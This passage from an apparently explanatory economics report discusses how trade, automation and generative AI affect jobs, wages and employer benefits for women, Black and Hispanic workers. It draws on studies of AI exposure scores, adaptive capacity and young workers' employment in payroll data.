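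The result depends heavily on which workers the study includes. In an earlier version, Tempesti followed people who worked in manufacturing in 1991 and found that Chinese imports had a significant positive effect on their benefits. Because the direction of the effect differs between the two starting years, neither result is strong evidence of how trade affects benefits in general.

Workers who leave employment, as most of the Black men who lost manufacturing jobs to Japanese imports did, lose all their wages and employer benefits. Government programs replace some of the loss. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) found in *The China Syndrome* that public payments for health care, disability, retirement and unemployment rose sharply in places more exposed to Chinese imports.

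The effect of automation on coverage is harder to determine. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate how robots affect employment and wages, not coverage, and the estimates for trade are a poor substitute. A factory losing sales to imports may cut benefits to survive, whereas one that buys robots may become more profitable and keep good benefits for a smaller staff. Benefits per remaining worker could then rise while displaced workers lose theirs.

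### The missing estimates by sex and race

None of these studies measures how premiums, trade or machines affect the benefit gap between women and men, or between white, Black and Hispanic workers. Such a measurement would connect research on benefit gaps with research on technology. Finkelstein and colleagues' results by sex come from a model, and Hager and colleagues' results by race come from applying the same premium to different earnings. Gao and colleagues don't report separate effects by sex or race, and Tempesti's main results are for all workers together.

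Which groups lose most when premiums rise depends on insurance coverage as well as pay, because the flat charge applies only to workers on their employer's plan. Black women may be especially exposed, since they earn less than white women on average but are more likely to have a plan through their own employer. Hispanic men are less exposed than their wages alone would predict because so many work for employers that offer no insurance, though this also means they have less coverage to lose. Higher premiums give employers no added reason to replace married women who use a husband's plan.

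Researchers could test these predictions with Gao and colleagues' data. The data include workers' sex, and the American Community Survey, which Gao and colleagues used to find workers' occupations, also records race and ethnicity.

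## Early evidence on artificial intelligence by gender and race

Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, mainly affects office and professional work. White and especially Asian workers are therefore more exposed to it than Black and Hispanic workers, and women are somewhat more exposed than men. Around 2020, researchers had expected automation to harm Black and Hispanic workers most. Since late 2022, employment of people in their early twenties has fallen in the jobs most exposed to generative AI. The fall seems to have been steeper for young women, but researchers disagree about how much of it AI caused.

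### Forecasts from 2019 and 2020

These forecasts generally combined a judgment of how easily machines could take over each kind of work with a count of who did that work. Researchers at UCLA used occupational data from the six states with the largest Latino populations. According to *Millions of Latinos at risk of job displacement by automation* (2020), more than 7.1 million Latinos were at risk, almost 40 percent of the Latino workforce in those states. Many worked in construction, hospitality, agriculture, and wholesale or retail trade, where the researchers considered jobs more susceptible to automation.

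Forecasts for Black workers followed the same reasoning. Forecasters thought clerical, production, food-service and repair jobs were at greatest risk, and Black workers held a disproportionate share of them, according to Work Shift, a news site about education and work. The National Urban League's *Automation Threatens The Future Of Black Workers In America* names education, health care, law and agriculture as the fields least likely to lose jobs to AI, and says Black men were underrepresented in them.

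Agriculture was therefore at risk in one forecast and safe in another. Law no longer looks safe, since lawyers now rank among the occupations most exposed to AI. The forecasters were mostly thinking of other machines, such as the self-service kiosks that fast-food restaurants had begun to install. Those machines could still replace many workers, so a low score for exposure to chatbots doesn't mean a job is safe from other kinds of automation.

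### How researchers score exposure to AI

Most of the recent scores start from the tasks listed in O\*NET for each occupation. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) rated whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, could at least double the speed of each task. A task scores 1 if the model could achieve that speedup alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise.

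If a clerk spends 50 percent of the day drafting letters (exposure score 1), 30 percent updating records (0.5) and 20 percent greeting visitors (0), the job's time-weighted exposure is 0.65. This score reflects the work AI could speed up, whether the result is fewer clerks or clerks who get more done.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, also calculates an "observed" score from what people use Claude for at work. A task counts fully if Claude does it automatically and half if a person does it with Claude's help. If a clerk's job is half letters and half records, and clerks use Claude only to help draft the letters, the job's observed exposure is 0.25. Language models could speed up 94 percent of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but people's use of Claude covered only 33 percent.

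Both measures have weaknesses. The ratings by Eloundou and colleagues reflect what models could do in early 2023, so they probably understate what current models can do. Claude's users may not be typical, since they use it heavily for programming.

*AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) used another measure, the share of all Claude conversations that concern an occupation's tasks. College teaching accounts for 20 percent of conversations, partly because the category combines 37 separate occupations. An occupation can therefore score high because it covers many kinds of work, even if AI affects each worker in it only moderately.

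### Exposure by sex, race and ethnicity

The Pew Research Center grouped jobs by their exposure to AI, using its researchers' own judgment of how far AI could affect different work activities. In 2022, 17 percent of men had jobs in the most exposed group and 24 percent in the least exposed, while women were about equally likely to be in either. Among Hispanic workers, 13 percent were in the most exposed jobs and 34 percent in the least exposed. Black workers were also more likely to be in the least exposed jobs than in the most exposed, by about 10 percentage points.

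Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns repeated the analysis with data on Claude's use and the 2024 household survey, and found a similar pattern. Women were more exposed than men in every racial group except Asian workers, though the difference was not statistically significant among Black workers. Exposure rose steeply with education, and the gender difference was negligible among highly educated workers. Most of the gender difference therefore seems to come from workers without advanced education, among whom women more often work in offices and men in manual jobs.

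Anthropic compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30 percent who had no observed exposure, such as cooks and dishwashers. Women's share of the exposed group was 16 percentage points higher than their share of the unexposed group, and white workers' share was 11 points higher. Workers in the exposed group were also almost twice as likely to be Asian and earned 47 percent more on average.

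The table gives the percentages of women and of men who worked in 2022 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to artificial intelligence. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) calculated these shares in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* for the American Community Survey, which represents the whole population, and for their sample of records from the payroll company ADP.

| Age | Men, national survey | Women, national survey | Men, payroll sample | Women, payroll sample |
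|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | 34.0 | 41.4 | 50.8 | 65.8 |
| 26–30 | 42.8 | 49.6 | 59.3 | 71.1 |
| 35–40 | 48.2 | 52.4 | 65.1 | 74.0 |
| 50 and over | 47.5 | 52.9 | 62.1 | 71.7 |

Clerical and professional jobs both score high because they consist largely of reading, writing and handling information. Earlier computers took over routine clerical tasks but made abstract tasks more valuable, whereas a language model can do part of a secretary's work and part of a lawyer's.

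AI could narrow or widen the Black–white wage gap. Hurst and colleagues estimated that the rising price of abstract tasks held back Black men's relative wages after 1980, because they were less likely than white men to hold jobs with many such tasks. If AI lowers the price of these tasks, the same mechanism would narrow the gap by reducing white men's pay. If AI makes the people who do these tasks more productive and better paid, the gap would widen further.

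### Who uses AI at work

Workers who learn to use AI may benefit from it, so differences in use could matter as much as differences in exposure. *AI and Emerging Risks for Women Workers* (Goldman, Coan and Gallagher Robbins 2026), a brief from the advocacy group National Partnership for Women & Families, cites an analysis of 18 studies that found women's use of generative AI was 25 percent below men's. Recent polls also found that women were less likely than men to report using it at work.

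The gender gap in overall use may have closed since those studies. People with typically female names made up 42 percent of ChatGPT's users between 2022 and 2024, but a slight majority by July 2025. More than 70 percent of ChatGPT messages are unrelated to work, so these figures don't show whether women have caught up with men in using it at work.

Women may also have more to lose by using AI openly. Goldman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged identical computer code. When they believed the programmer had used AI, they rated the programmer as less competent, and the penalty was more than twice as large for female programmers as for male programmers.

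Work Shift reported that Black workers and students were ahead in adopting AI but needed more training. About 60 percent of Black women said AI was affecting their jobs, a smaller share than among men.

How people use AI probably matters more than how much they use it. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns found lower wages in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, and higher wages where they use it as a collaborator. But the comparison is between occupations at one point in time, and jobs that were already well paid may simply lend themselves to collaboration.

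### Which exposed workers could change jobs

A software developer and a secretary can have similar exposure to AI but very different prospects if they lose their jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre 2026) measures this difference with an index of "adaptive capacity" for 356 occupations, which cover 96 percent of the workforce. The index combines workers' savings, the share aged 55 or over, the density of jobs where they live, and how well their skills transfer to other occupations.

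The skill measure for occupation *i* is

transferability = Σ [employment in *j* × similarity of *i* and *j* × (1 + growth of *j*)] ÷ Σ [employment in *j* × (1 + growth of *j*)],

summed over possible destinations *j*, with growth taken from official projections for 2024 to 2034. Suppose there are only two destinations. One employs 2 million people, has a similarity of 0.9 and will shrink by 10 percent. The other employs 1 million, has a similarity of 0.6 and will grow by 20 percent. Transferability is then (1.62 + 0.72) ÷ (1.8 + 1.2), or 0.78. Skills that suit a shrinking occupation count for less.

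Manning and Aguirre put the four components on a common scale, averaged them with equal weight and ranked the occupations from 0 to 100. The table gives some of their results for highly exposed occupations.

| Occupation | Exposure (0–100) | Adaptive capacity (0–100) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | 59 | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
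| Medical secretaries | 62 | 23 | 831,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58 | 30 | 965,000 |
| Computer and information systems managers | 56 | 99 | 646,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60 | 100 | 385,000 |

Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, while 6.1 million were in occupations in the bottom quarter for that capacity. Women made up about 86 percent of this last group, or 5.2 million, according to Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*. The gender difference is modest in overall exposure but very large among exposed workers who are also poorly placed to find other work.

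Goldman and colleagues added data on race and ethnicity for the 15 highly exposed occupations with the lowest capacity. Their list is somewhat broader than the group of 6.1 million because it includes receptionists and four other occupations that rank above the bottom quarter. Women held 83 percent of the jobs in these 15 occupations. Women of color held 31 percent, compared with less than a fifth of jobs overall. White women's and Latinas' shares of these jobs were each nearly double their shares of the workforce, and Black women's share was more than one and a half times their share of the workforce.

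Averages for whole racial and ethnic groups hide differences between men and women. Hispanic workers as a group have low exposure to artificial intelligence because so many of the men work in construction and similar jobs, but Latinas are heavily overrepresented in the clerical jobs where displacement would probably do the most harm.

The index gives everyone in an occupation the same score, so it overstates how easily Black and Hispanic secretaries could cope with losing a job if they have less savings than white secretaries. It also relies on studies of fairly isolated layoffs. A secretary who loses one job can usually look for a similar one, but finding it would be much harder if AI reduced demand for secretaries everywhere at once.

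### Young workers in payroll records

Exposure scores can't show whether anyone has lost work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for job losses in ADP's records of full-time workers at a fixed set of firms, which employed 3.5 to 5 million people a month between January 2021 and June 2026. They found no sign that losses were widespread. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, compared with 6 percent overall.

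Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to artificial intelligence and rose about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap came from weaker hiring, not more departures, and base pay changed little. Older workers had no comparable gap.

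Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and did not fall in the same way where people mainly use it to help them do their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from experience, which would explain why older workers have so far been safer.

Employment fell more among young women than among young men, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues link to women's larger share of exposed jobs. A rough calculation assumes that women and men had the same change in employment within each exposure group. Under that assumption, the mix of jobs in the payroll sample would produce a fall of about 4 percent for young women and 1 percent for young men. With the national mix of jobs, employment would rise by about 1 percent for young women and 3 percent for young men. The payroll sample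 therefore probably exaggerates both the decline and the difference between the sexes.

Black and Hispanic workers' lower exposure suggests that fewer of them were affected. But the main results combine workers of all races, so they don't show whether employers that cut hiring turned away Black and white applicants equally. In the résumé experiment by Braun and colleagues, discrimination was worst in jobs with many analytical and interpersonal tasks, so employers may not have treated the two groups equally.

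### Other explanations for the decline

Critics disputed the first version of these findings as soon as it appeared in August 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI is the cause, and they tested several other explanations.

One objection to attributing the decline to AI is that AI-exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT, as Frank and colleagues (2026) found. In the payroll data, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, then fell about 30. The first 13 points of that fall could be a return to normal, but the other 17 are harder to explain this way because the decline continued for more than three years after the earlier gain had disappeared.

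Interest rates also began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. After adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the estimated decline in the most AI-exposed fifth is 18 percent relative to the least exposed. Lambert and Schindler (2026) blame remote work, which may make employers less willing to train beginners. Accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link with AI in their data, which come from online professional profiles and job postings. In the payroll data, the same adjustment reduces the estimate only from 18 to 15 percent.

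Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation changes the estimate most, halving it to 9 percent. In a larger sample of firms, the remaining effect is not statistically significant. This adjustment is right if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn in college, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

The size of the national decline is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed in the payroll sample, but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, which is within the margin of error. The two sources' estimates are close for professional, information and financial services and differ most for education, health and public administration, where many women work.

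Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment in the household survey among the workers most exposed to AI. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was about 14 percent lower than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant. Both findings can be true because a graduate who isn't hired into one of these occupations may stay in school or take other work, and so not count as unemployed. Researchers have also reported weaker hiring of young workers in exposed occupations in the United Kingdom, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

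On balance, the decline in hiring for white-collar jobs looks real, and AI plausibly caused part of it, but the 19 percent figure is a poor estimate for the whole economy.

### Benefits in exposed jobs

Workers who lose a job exposed to AI probably lose benefits as well as wages. This is an inference from pay and occupation, because these studies measure exposure and employment, not benefits. Exposed workers earn more than average, and employers spend more on benefits per dollar of wages in better-paid jobs.

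Service occupations pay, on average, 23 percent less in wages and 40 percent less in benefits than office support occupations. If a clerk who earns $25 an hour in wages and $10 in benefits moved to service work and her pay fell by those percentages, she would lose $5.75 an hour in wages and $4.00 in benefits. A study of wages alone would miss about two-fifths of the loss.

The loss of benefits would vary between groups. A married woman on her husband's health plan would keep her insurance, but Black women would be more likely to lose theirs because they more often get it through their own employer. People under 26 can often stay on a parent's plan, so for those who aren't hired, the larger loss may be an employer's retirement contributions.

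Many of the jobs that older forecasts considered at risk of automation offered fewer benefits. In California, a quarter of Latino men in high-risk occupations had no health insurance, compared with 8 percent of non-Latino men in the same jobs, according to the UCLA Latino Policy and Politics Institute. If AI displaces office workers first, it could narrow some racial and ethnic gaps in benefits because white workers would lose good benefits, while also harming the Black and Hispanic women who had moved into office jobs.

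### Labor's share of national income

Labor's share of national income, which counts both wages and employer benefits, has been falling in 2026. This share can fall without changing how pay is divided among workers. Suppose that out of every $100 of income, men receive $30 in compensation and women $22. If labor's share falls from 52 to 50 percent and both groups lose the same proportion, men's compensation falls to $28.85 and women's to $21.15, but women still receive 73 cents for each dollar men receive.

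A falling labor share, whether or not automation is the cause, could widen gaps in living standards that pay ratios don't capture. Workers who own stock, often through a retirement account, get back some of what labor loses to profits, and white workers contribute more to these accounts on average than Black and Hispanic workers do.
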